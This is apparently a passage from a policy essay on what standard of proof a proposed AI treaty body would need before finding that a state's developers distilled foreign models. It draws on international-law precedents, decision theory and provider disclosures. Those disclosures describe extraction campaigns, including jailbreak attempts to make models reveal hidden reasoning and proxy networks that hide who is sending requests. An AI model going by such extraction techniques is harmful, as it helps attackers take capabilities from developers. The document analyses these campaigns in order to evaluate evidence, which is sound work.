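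The International Court of Justice confirmed its approach in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* on 19 November 2026, and this time the accuser won. Becker and Trapp (2026) note in *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* that the Court had never before held a state directly responsible for committing genocide. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), the majority of nine was "fully convinced" that Myanmar's forces had intended to destroy a substantial part of the country's Rohingya population. The six dissenting judges accepted that the forces had committed serious abuses, but thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could also reasonably explain them.

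The judges disagreed mainly about inference. When the Court infers genocidal intent from a pattern of conduct, it asks whether that intent is the only inference a reasonable person could draw. Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, distinguishes this rule from the standard of proof and reports critics' view that the Court's present requirements make genocide almost impossible to prove. In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Marko Milanovic concludes that the Court kept both the high standard of proof and the strict rule of inference, but assessed the evidence much more flexibly than before. He sees some validity in the dissenters' complaint that the majority claimed to follow the old cases but undermined them in practice.

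Scholars have found only a loose system in the Court's decisions. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) identifies three standards in the case law, including a preponderance of the evidence and a prima facie standard under which evidence counts as conclusive if the other side does not rebut it. Bills, in a thesis at Lund University, finds that the standard adapts to the context within certain limits. *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* argues that the standard has been unclear even among cases on the same subject. Negotiators of an AI treaty should therefore write the standard into the text, because they cannot predict which one a tribunal would choose.

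### Trail Smelter and the World Trade Organization

The closest precedent for the facts of a distillation dispute is an air pollution case between Canada and the United States. From the 1920s, a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide down the Columbia River valley into Washington State. The two countries agreed to arbitration by a three-member tribunal advised by two scientists. In its final award in 1941, the tribunal held that a state may not let its territory be used to cause injury by fumes in another state if the case is serious and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury.

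American lawyers use "clear and convincing evidence" for a standard between the ordinary civil one and the criminal one. The standard affected the award in the *Trail Smelter* case. The United States claimed about $2 million for damage since 1932. The tribunal accepted that fumes had harmed crops and timber but rejected other parts of the claim as unproved, and in 1938 it awarded $78,000. It was less strict about amounts. Once the United States had proved that the fumes did damage, the tribunal was willing to estimate how much by reasonable inference, since the polluter should not benefit from uncertainty that its own conduct had created. Its final award also limited the smelter's emissions and required instruments to monitor them.

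The treaty body could borrow that distinction. It could require clear and convincing evidence that a developer trained on the teacher's outputs, but accept an estimate of how many tokens it used, as long as the estimate was safely above the minimum volume. The arbitrators had an easier task in one respect, because Canada had agreed beforehand to answer for the smelter and they never had to decide whether a private company's conduct counted as the state's own.

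The World Trade Organization (WTO) has concentrated on the burden of proof and said little about how convinced its adjudicators must be. In *US – Wool Shirts and Blouses*, a 1997 dispute over US restrictions on imports from India, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the party asserting a claim or defence must first produce enough evidence to raise a presumption that it is true. The burden then shifts to the other party, which loses unless it rebuts the presumption. The Appellate Body declined to specify how much evidence is enough, because the amount varies from case to case.

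India met its burden of proof largely with the Americans' own published analysis, which had not examined all the economic factors that the textiles agreement required. The United States had withdrawn the restriction by then, so India gained little beyond the ruling. Normally a losing member has to bring its measure into line with the rules, and if it doesn't, the winner can obtain permission to retaliate. WTO members adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. This reverses the consensus rule in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

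The WTO's prima facie rule would suit an accuser in a distillation dispute. The United States would present logs that connect a developer with millions of exchanges, perhaps with tests of the student model, and China would then have to produce evidence in reply or lose. This is usually fair in trade disputes, because the respondent's laws and official reports are public and it can explain them. A state accused of distillation may have to obtain a private company's training records before it can answer, and it would also have to show that certain text is absent from them. A treaty that adopted the rule would therefore need to specify what evidence raises the presumption, and resemblance between two models should probably not be enough by itself.

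### Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors

Arms-control bodies are the nearest institutional model for a treaty on AI, and their findings are partly political. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employs inspectors, but its 35-state Board of Governors votes on whether a state has failed to comply. The Agency's statute sets no standard of proof. Under the statute, a Board that finds non-compliance must call on the state to remedy it and must report the matter to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

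The evidence was hardest to judge in Syria's case. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria. Syria said that the building had been a non-nuclear military site, cleared away the ruins and let inspectors in once, in June 2008. The inspectors had satellite images, information about Syrian purchases and some particles of processed uranium. In May 2011 the Agency's director general reported that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. Two weeks later the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Its resolution left out the words "very likely" and treated the undeclared reactor as a fact. The Board referred the matter to the Security Council, which took no action.

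By 2005 the basic facts about Iran were hardly in dispute, since Iran had acknowledged much of the undeclared work that inspectors had uncovered. The Board voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance. It waited until February 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions that December.

The IAEA Board's June 2025 finding of non-compliance, by contrast, relied heavily on Iran's failure to cooperate. Inspectors had detected uranium at places that Iran had never declared, and for years Iran had given explanations that the Agency did not regard as technically credible. The Board also invoked a clause in the IAEA's standard safeguards agreements that lets it report a state if the Agency is "not able to verify" that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The finding passed by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, and Israel attacked Iran the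 next day. The vote may not have caused the attack, but a body that weighs the harm of a mistaken finding has to consider how other states may use it.

The "not able to verify" clause is less suited to distillation than to uranium, although it would spare the accuser the hardest part of the proof. It works tolerably for uranium because a state can weigh the material and record it, so a gap in the accounts is meaningful. Nobody keeps comparable accounts of text, so the treaty body could not verify for any state with a large AI industry that no developer had trained on foreign outputs. Under such a clause, it could report all of these states, including the United States.

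The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has stated its standard of proof openly. In 2018 its member states created an Investigation and Identification Team to establish who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The team adopted the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which UN commissions of inquiry also use. In April 2020 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Syria had refused to cooperate, so the team worked from interviews, munition fragments and samples whose chemical profile matched the Syrian government's method of making sarin. It also considered whether someone else could have carried out or staged the attacks.

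The team described itself as a fact-finding body with no power to make judicial findings or to rule that Syria had violated the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its report still led the organisation's Executive Council to give Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities. Syria did not do so, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its voting rights by 87 votes to 15. They acted on both the investigators' findings and Syria's refusal to put matters right, which they could observe directly.

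Other tribunals consider how a fact-finder reached its conclusions. In the Myanmar case, EJIL: Talk! reports, the International Court of Justice treated a UN mission's findings with some caution because the mission had needed only reasonable grounds to believe them, though the court considered its methods rigorous. The court gave considerable weight to a second UN body that had gathered evidence with the criminal standard in mind. An American agency that wants its conclusions used in proceedings before the treaty body would benefit from recording the standard of proof it applied. The NSA, CISA and FBI did not record one for the individual companies in their advisory.

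### The cost of each kind of error

Decision theory offers a way to derive a standard instead of borrowing one. The law professor John Kaplan applied it to trials in 1968. The treaty body can make two mistakes: it can find a violation that did not happen, at a cost of C_w, or miss one that did, at a cost of C_m. Let p be the probability, on all the evidence, that the violation happened. If the body finds a violation, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_w. If it declines, the expected cost is p × C_m. It should therefore find a violation when

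(1 − p) × C_w < p × C_m

which rearranges to

p > C_w / (C_w + C_m)

The threshold depends only on how harmful a wrong finding is relative to a missed violation. In one case, a wrong finding would let other parties cut the accused state off from advanced chips and might cause the treaty to collapse, whereas a missed violation would mean that one more student model was somewhat better than it should have been. If the wrong finding is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, which is the ordinary civil standard. If a missed violation is three times as harmful as a wrong finding, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, and the body should act on some allegations that are probably false.

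An accuser can work out how strong its evidence must be by stating the same rule in odds. The table gives the combined likelihood ratio the evidence must exceed if the treaty body starts at even odds, and if it starts at 1 to 9.

| Cost of a wrong finding to cost of a missed violation | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed from even odds | Likelihood ratio needed from odds of 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
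| 9 to 1 | 90% | 9 | 81 |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 3 | 27 |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 1 | 9 |
| 1 to 3 | 25% | 1/3 | 3 |

The hypothetical test in which a student model calls itself by its teacher's name had a likelihood ratio of 4. If the treaty body starts from even odds, a positive result raises the probability that the allegation is true to 80%, which meets the 75% threshold but not the 90% one. If it starts from odds of 1 to 9, the same result raises the probability to about 31%, which meets only the 25% threshold.

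Legal standards of proof do not translate neatly into these percentages, and tribunals avoid converting them. In a survey of American federal judges that C. M. A. McCauliff published in 1982, the average answer was about 90% for proof beyond reasonable doubt and about 75% for clear and convincing evidence, but individual judges gave widely different figures.

The threshold applies to the violation as a whole, which is stricter than applying it to each element. The model clause has four elements. If they were independent and the treaty body were 90% sure of each, the probability that all four were true would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. To be 90% sure of the violation, it would have to be more than 97% sure of each element. But the elements are not independent, since a developer that bought thousands of accounts under false names is also more likely to have trained on what it got. Being 90% sure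 of each element would therefore make the probability of a violation between 66% and 90%. The treaty should still say whether the standard applies to each element or to the complete breach.

A more serious objection is that the parties will disagree about how harmful each kind of mistake is. The United States has most of the models worth distilling and will worry about missed violations, while China expects to be the accused and will worry about wrong findings. Both have a good idea which side of a future case they will be on, so they lack the uncertainty that sometimes helps negotiators settle such questions fairly. The rule cannot resolve this disagreement, but it does make each side say how much harm it thinks a mistake would do, which is easier to argue about than whether evidence is "credible".

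### A different standard at each stage

The costs change as a case proceeds, and on this reasoning the standard should change with them.

An inquiry puts little burden on an innocent state, which receives a notice, asks a company some questions and sends an answer. Failing to open one may do considerable harm, because evidence may be lost as providers delete old logs and developers replace old models. A threshold of 25% seems reasonable, and one could argue for a lower one. Many inquiries would then concern innocent companies, including nearly three in four of those just over the threshold. A rival could exploit the low threshold by filing a new allegation every month, so the treaty might limit how often a party can bring one without new evidence.

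Demanding access is more intrusive because inspectors who read a company's training data learn its most valuable secrets. If some of them report to a foreign government, a wrongly accused developer suffers the kind of loss that the model clause is meant to prevent. But without access, the treaty body may never learn whether the developer used the outputs for training. If these risks roughly balance, even odds look like a defensible threshold. The threshold also depends on how the inspection works. If a neutral expert could search the data for specified outputs and report only whether they were there, a mistaken demand would do much less harm, and the body could order the search on weaker evidence.

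A finding of breach publicly labels a state a violator, and other governments will act on that label whatever the treaty provides. *Trail Smelter* is the best guide because it too concerned cross-border harm by a private company, proved largely through experts. Its standard of "clear and convincing" evidence would put the threshold at around 75% probability, which is appropriate if a wrong finding is three times as harmful as a missed violation.

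For sanctions the cost rule seems to require still more, perhaps 90%. But if sanctions had a separate standard, a treaty body that was 80% sure would declare a breach and then refuse to act on it. The WTO and the OPCW suggest a better arrangement, in which the penalty follows when a state fails to correct the breach by a deadline. That failure is usually easy to establish. An innocent state might still refuse on principle to correct something it had not done. But it would have had a chance to avoid the penalty, for example by letting an expert search the records, so a mistake would do less harm.

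Scher and colleagues' draft does not grade its standards in this way. It allows an inspection on "credible information" and protective actions, up to military strikes, on "credible evidence". A mistaken strike is vastly worse than a mistaken inspection, so the almost identical wording looks like an oversight. The drafters could reply that a missed violation would be vastly worse than a mistaken strike, because it might lead to human extinction. If C_m were 99 times C_w, the threshold would be 1%. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends entirely on an estimate that many governments would reject. Nobody has made a comparable claim about a single act of distillation, so the draft's standard for strikes should not carry over to it.

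### The case for one high standard

Several considerations favour requiring clear and convincing evidence, or more, before the treaty body takes any step against a state.

Qualifiers tend to get lost when conclusions are repeated. The conclusion that Syria "very likely" had a reactor became a plain finding in two weeks, and the House committee's "highly likely" became an unqualified claim in the majority's press release on the same day. If the treaty body announced that it had reasonable grounds to suspect China, many newspapers and some legislatures would say that it had found China guilty. China would then suffer much of the harm of a finding without the protection of the higher standard of proof that a finding requires.

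A low threshold also favours the party that gathers the most intelligence and has the largest companies, because it can raise many suspicions. States that expect to be accused may decline to join, and a treaty without China would be of little use against distillation in China. A single standard is simpler too, because judges and diplomats may not be able to distinguish four levels of confidence reliably, and each additional level gives the parties something more to litigate.

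However, if the treaty body had to meet a high standard at every stage, it often could not. The evidence of training use is in the developer's files. A body that must be 90% sure before it may ask for those files will seldom see them, and a developer could avoid any finding by keeping its records private. The International Court of Justice has dealt with this problem by keeping its standard high but drawing inferences generously, in Corfu and perhaps again in the Myanmar case. This lets a court do justice where direct proof is unavailable, but makes it hard to tell what standard the court is really applying. Higgins took no position on whether the Court had weighed the evidence correctly in 2003, but objected that nobody could tell what standard it required. The recent dissenters complained that the majority had kept the old standard in name and relaxed it in practice.

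The two positions are compatible if the treaty uses low thresholds only for steps that accuse nobody in public. The treaty body could open an inquiry on reasonable grounds and order access if it thought a violation more likely than not. Both steps would be confidential. Every public finding would need clear and convincing evidence of the whole breach, and only a refusal to remedy it could lead to sanctions. Confidentiality would be hard to maintain, since the accuser may already have gone to the press, as American companies and officials have done since January 2025. But the treaty body would not be adding its authority to an accusation it had not yet tested.

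On this scale, the published accusations would probably justify an inquiry into several of the named companies. They are less likely to justify an order for access, because the accusers have published totals and descriptions but not the underlying records of accounts and exchanges that the treaty body would want.

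## Examining the provider's logs

Provider logs are the best evidence an accuser can gather without the accused state's help, and any order for access to a developer's files would probably depend on them. In 2026 American providers published some of what their logs contain. Anthropic made three disclosures, in which the totals for a single developer ranged from 150,000 exchanges to more than 151 million, and OpenAI and Google published shorter accounts. The treaty body would have to understand how a provider attributes millions of separate requests to one company, and how often that attribution might be wrong.

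### From a single request to a named company

A provider can log the metadata of each exchange, meaning the time, the account, the model, the network address and details of the software that sent the request. It may also keep the text of the request and the answer. Its account records include an email address, a means of payment and a registration date.

A single exchange reveals very little about its purpose. Anthropic's February disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), gives an example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning in full. Any business might send that prompt. Such prompts were suspicious because variations of them arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

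An investigator who notices this repetition then looks for signs that one operator controls the accounts. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which suggested that someone was spreading a workload across them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a trade-press summary of the September advisory, also lists similar registration details and frequent switching between models as signs. The NSA, CISA and the FBI also advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage.

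The operator behind a group of accounts could still be a developer, a proxy reseller or a legitimate software company with many servers. To name a developer, Anthropic relied on network addresses, request metadata, technical infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers through metadata. In the Moonshot AI case, metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic used metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing against the company's published product roadmap.

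Metadata that leads to a particular researcher is strong evidence if an outsider could not have known or forged it, but Anthropic has not said what the metadata was. Anyone can copy details from a public profile, although a reseller would have little obvious reason to impersonate Moonshot's managers. A match with the roadmap is the weakest evidence, because competing developers often work on the same skills at the same time.

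Anthropic also observed that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. According to SecureWorld, the American agencies take this as a sign that MiniMax was monitoring the provider and had its infrastructure ready. But programmers who rent access through a reseller also tend to switch to the newest model as soon as it comes out. The switch would be stronger evidence of distillation if the redirected requests kept the same repetitive structure, since ordinary customers have no reason to send repetitive requests.

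Metadata may also be missing, because some intermediaries obscure it automatically, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI. Investigators who rely on logs will therefore identify careless developers more reliably than careful ones, and the companies they name may not be the ones that distil most.

### Anthropic's three disclosures

In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Moonshot used hundreds of the accounts, which leaves roughly 23,000 for the other two. The account total is hard to interpret because Anthropic also describes a single proxy network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. If the total includes that network, most of the 24,000 accounts belonged to a reseller, and some may never have carried a distillation request.

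The June disclosure was a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that the letter accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts over 45 days. The story mentions no grounds for naming Alibaba.

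Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) names seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them, each for a different period. The daily averages in the table are these totals divided by the number of days in each period.

| Disclosure | Developer | Period | Exchanges (more than) | Average per day | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | 150,000 | – | Not given separately |
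| February | Moonshot AI | Not given | 3.4 million | – | Hundreds |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | 13 million | – | Not given separately |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 | Almost 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million | Nearly 5,000 in one pool, others in a second |
| September | Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 during one ten-day episode |
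| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | Not given |
| September | Z.AI (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 during one ten-day episode |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 | More than 1,500 |

The figure of 151 million is for Alibaba alone, as Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) also reports. The totals cover different periods, so ranking the companies by them is misleading. For example, DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

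Adding the June and September figures for Alibaba would count the period from 1 May to 5 June twice. Only the last nine days of April are in the June figure but not the September one. At the June figure's average daily rate, those days account for about 9 × 640,000 = 5.8 million exchanges, so the total from 22 April to the end of July is roughly 157 million, compared with 180 million from simple addition.

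If the exchanges reported in the June letter came at a steady rate, about 23 million of them fell between 1 May and 5 June. That leaves some 128 million for the remaining 56 days, or 2.3 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. Alibaba's campaign may have grown after Anthropic reported it. Or Anthropic may have later recognised as Alibaba's some traffic it had missed in June, which would mean that its attribution method had changed between the two disclosures.

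The account numbers don't match either. Anthropic counted almost 25,000 accounts in June. In September it described two main pools, one of nearly 5,000 accounts and the other of unstated size, and said more than 3,500 accounts were in use at the peak. These figures may be compatible if the June number includes every account that appeared even briefly. A single list of accounts, with the dates and number of exchanges for each, would show whether they are.

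Anthropic expresses "high confidence" in its September attributions but gives fewer grounds for them than it gave for its February ones. It reports that Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning by adding the same instruction to each request, then turned the answers into training examples. The repeated instruction is good evidence that the requests came from one automated system, but it does not show who owned that system. Anthropic does not explain how it identified Alibaba as the owner.

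Anthropic's account also appears to conflict with the advisory that American agencies had published two days earlier. In it, NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic writes that only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable or Mythos model. The only attempt to distill Fable that it describes is by Z.AI, which eventually gave up, and what Anthropic writes about Moonshot mainly concerns Opus, another Claude model. Anthropic presented its cases as examples, so it may have left out a campaign by Moonshot against Fable, and the agencies may have their own sources. Anthropic's logs should show which account is right.

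### What OpenAI and Google have published

OpenAI has published less about its grounds. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, quotes its February memo as describing "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees", without explaining the association. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, released on 30 September, reports that an effort to extract the protected reasoning of the company's models began in the first week of July. It describes the activity as "consistent with" distillation, which does not rule out other explanations.

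OpenAI linked a core cluster of that activity to people associated with Moonshot AI. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. Still, attributing one cluster is more careful than attributing a whole campaign. The claim also fits Anthropic's, since both companies say Moonshot was behind attempts to recover hidden reasoning in July 2026, on separate systems.

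How much OpenAI's account adds to the evidence depends on how OpenAI identified Moonshot. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories. If OpenAI found its cluster by searching for network addresses that Anthropic had supplied, it observed the traffic independently but relied on Anthropic to attribute that traffic to Moonshot.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes the company's defences. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, OpenAI has been closing thousands to tens of thousands of linked accounts in a week, often a whole network at once. Closing whole networks makes sense as a defence, because a distiller who loses one account uses another. But closing a reseller's entire network also cuts off its ordinary customers, so the number of closed accounts is weak evidence of distillation.

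The same outlet describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained copies of one student model on different data. Students that learned from the teacher's full reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than students that saw only summaries and final answers. Both kinds of text are outputs under the model clause, but logs should still record which kind the customer received, because that affects how much harm a violation did.

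Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that an unnamed distiller used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google's analysts inferred from the breadth of the questions that the distiller wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. They also report extraction attempts by private companies and researchers worldwide. A treaty body therefore should not assume that an unidentified distiller is Chinese.

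Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls Google's publication a self-assessment that casts the company as both victim and hero. That criticism applies to all the providers' publications, although Google had less to gain from exaggerating because it accused no competitor by name.

### Resellers, relays and purchased transcripts

When a developer uses a model through a proxy reseller, the provider's logs record the reseller's account and may contain nothing about the developer. One account that Anthropic investigated because of a biology request turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. An investigator who assumed one user per account would have attributed all of those messages to a single researcher.

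The largest accusation, Anthropic's against Alibaba, has the same problem. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Shared payment cards and network addresses may therefore show only that several developers used the same reseller. Anthropic would have to sort the requests one by one to identify Alibaba's, perhaps using the fixed instruction, and it has not published how it did this.

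The uncertainty may not matter much for Alibaba. If nine-tenths of the 151 million exchanges belonged to somebody else, Alibaba would still have made about 15 million. At a thousand tokens per answer, that is some 15 billion tokens, which is probably well above any minimum volume that negotiators would choose. But if only a tenth of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure were its own, they would come to 15 million tokens, and the case against it could fail on volume alone.

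A developer can also obtain a teacher's outputs without sending any requests. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's Claude conversations from data vendors. The vendors had got them from applications and routing services that recorded their users' exchanges. These conversations came from ordinary use, so they look ordinary in the provider's logs. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that the reseller's purpose was to collect training data. That is plausible, although a reseller might also leave out Chinese models because its customers can easily get them elsewhere.

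Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. In February, Anthropic had named narrow focus and repetitive structure as hallmarks of distillation. Customers' requests vary widely, so a detection system that searched only for those hallmarks would miss most of this traffic.

Some customers use services with zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep the content of exchanges and so has no text to examine. Anthropic found that a platform for life-science researchers had used such a service to hide what its users were asking. In a case like that, the provider might be able to prove the volume of traffic, but not that the exchanges were related to training.

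Resellers may have the best records of who sent a request, because they have to charge their customers and often save the exchanges. The treaty body should ask for these records as well, though it would need the Chinese government's help to get them from a reseller operating in China.

### What the logs reveal about training

Even a large number of exchanges does not prove training. In one ten-day episode, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude, but Anthropic claims only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of such exchanges. Some of the 23 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot may only have served customers. Relaying requests for that purpose might deceive the customers and break Anthropic's terms, but it would not violate the model clause.

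Totals can also count the same material more than once. Z.AI sent Claude's captured reasoning back to Claude to clean up for training, and Anthropic counted 770,609 such exchanges in ten days. A piece of reasoning that Z.AI extracted in one exchange and cleaned in another appears twice in the logs but perhaps only once in the training set. The cleaned text is still an output of Claude, so training on it would fall under the clause.

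The pattern of requests can be good evidence of purpose, as with the jailbreaks in the agencies' advisory. One developer, which Anthropic does not name, sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different method to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. The developer then used the successful methods in a larger campaign.

The logs may occasionally contain nearly direct evidence of training. Programmers who use Claude as a coding assistant give it their code, file names and error messages. Anthropic reports that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. If the logs include a script that loads Claude's answers into a training run, followed by progress reports from that run, they are much stronger evidence than another ten million exchanges would be. Anthropic has not published any such extract. The treaty body should ask for one first,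 then check whether the run produced a covered model or was only an experiment.

Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used the harvested reasoning to improve Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The accuser would have to match each version with exchanges that predate its release, as with the agencies' list for DeepSeek.

### False alarms

A detection system can be very accurate and still flag more innocent accounts than guilty ones, if guilty accounts are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to distillers. Its system flags 99% of the distillers' accounts and only 0.1% of the others. It then flags 4,950 distillers' accounts and 9,995 others, and the probability that a flagged account belongs to a distiller is

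4,950 / (4,950 + 9,995) ≈ 33%

Now suppose investigators look for another sign, such as a payment card shared with a known distiller, and find it in 80% of distillers' accounts and 1% of others. Suppose also that innocent accounts are equally likely to show this sign whether or not the system flagged them. The table shows how many accounts remain at each step.

| | Distillers' accounts | Other accounts | Probability that an account is a distiller's |
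|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 5,000 | 9,995,000 | 0.05% |
| Flagged by the system | 4,950 | 9,995 | 33% |
| Flagged, and showing the other sign | 3,960 | 100 | 98% |

The likelihood ratios give the same answer. The flag has a ratio of 99/0.1 = 990, and the shared card has a ratio of 80/1 = 80. The starting odds are 1 to 1,999, so the final odds are 990 × 80 / 1,999, or about 40 to 1.

All these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If 25,000 of the accounts belonged to distillers, the flag alone would give a probability of about 71%.

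The assumption of independence is the most doubtful part of the example. If the system flags accounts because they belong to a proxy network, many of the innocent accounts it flags will belong to customers of the same reseller, who may well share its payment cards. If half of the innocent flagged accounts show the other sign for this reason, 4,998 of them remain alongside the 3,960 distillers' accounts, and the probability falls from 98% to 44%.

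Even a correct flag does not identify the developer. If a provider wrongly concludes that a reseller's main customer is Alibaba, it misattributes every exchange in the group, and a larger volume of exchanges does not correct the error. A total of 151 million exchanges makes it practically certain that someone ran an industrial operation, but the case that Alibaba ran it may depend on a few pieces of metadata.

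No provider has published error rates for its attributions to companies. SecureWorld points out that a distiller can be hard to tell from a large business customer or someone running benchmarks, and that a provider could either miss a distiller or wrongly flag a legitimate customer. Many false alarms are tolerable when a provider only asks customers to verify their identity, as Anthropic sometimes does, but not when a treaty body is deciding whether to accuse a state.

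### What the treaty body should require

The treaty body should treat the provider as an interested witness. Anthropic, like OpenAI, competes with the developers it accuses. In February it argued that distillation strengthened the case for restricting chip exports. According to the risk intelligence company RANE (2026), Anthropic used its June letter to ask Congress to limit China's access to American computing power and to clarify antitrust rules so that laboratories could share information about distillation.

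Anthropic was also planning to sell shares to the public, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, linked the accusation to doubts about how well the company could defend its lead. The share sale gives Anthropic mixed motives, because investors might welcome the claim that Chinese competitors owe their progress to copying but won't like learning that Claude is so easy to copy. Some of Anthropic's disclosures are embarrassing, including that one operator it had banned was back within days. That makes it less likely that Anthropic invented its account, but the account could still contain honest mistakes or selective disclosure.

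Preserving logs is the most urgent requirement, because providers may delete them before a dispute begins. The treaty should require the accuser to preserve the relevant records from the day it gives notice of a suspected violation. The United States would need a law requiring its companies to comply, since it cannot count on them to do so voluntarily. After a different cybersecurity incident, members of Congress complained in a letter published by Rep. Casar's office that OpenAI had not yet released the relevant logs.

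The body also needs some assurance that nobody has altered the records since, which hashes can provide. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. With a sound method, nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. If a provider deposits hashes of its logs with a neutral third party, which stamps them with the date, examiners can later confirm that the logs have not changed since that day.

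Hashing can protect other customers' privacy too. The provider hashes each record, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until a single hash remains, which it deposits. It can later prove that a particular record was in the day's batch by producing that record and a few of the intermediate hashes, about 22 for a day with three million exchanges. The examiners would learn nothing about the content of the other records.

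A hash proves only that the file has not changed since the deposit. A dishonest provider could invent entries first and hash them afterwards. Providers should therefore make deposits routinely, before any dispute arises. For the same reason, examiners should compare the logs with records the provider does not control, such as those of payment processors and the cloud platforms through which some customers reach the models.

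The provider should also keep a chain of custody, a record of who held the evidence and what they did to it, starting when someone exports records for the case. It should include the exact search that produced the export, because the examiners cannot judge the total number of exchanges without it. A search for every exchange from a certain range of network addresses could give a very different total from a search for a particular instruction.

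The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A provider that does this must log the altered answer the customer received, since that is the text a student model could have learned from. The altered answers could also serve as marked outputs in tests of the student model.

The examiners should read a random sample of the 151 million exchanges rather than rely on summaries. If they draw 400 at random and conclude that 380 belong to Alibaba's system, the true proportion is very likely between about 93% and 97%. The size of the full set hardly affects this margin. Exchanges from the same account resemble one another, so the examiners should take a larger sample, spread over many accounts and dates. They should choose the sample themselves, and the provider should mix in exchanges from unrelated heavy users without telling the examiners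 which ones were added.

The provider should disclose the error rates of its detection system, and the body should test how accurately the provider attributes accounts to companies. Neutral testers could open accounts through resellers, use some to imitate distillation and others for ordinary work, and then ask the provider who was behind each one. The provider would learn the correct answers only after submitting its own. The test could not reproduce everything a determined developer would do, but it would give the body a measured error rate instead of an unquantified claim of "high confidence".

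Records from a second provider are useful because a developer that distils one model often distils others. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing activity across providers, cloud platforms and intermediaries. To keep the comparison independent, each provider should deposit its attribution with the third party before seeing the other's. Anthropic and OpenAI could still do this for campaigns they have not yet discussed with each other.

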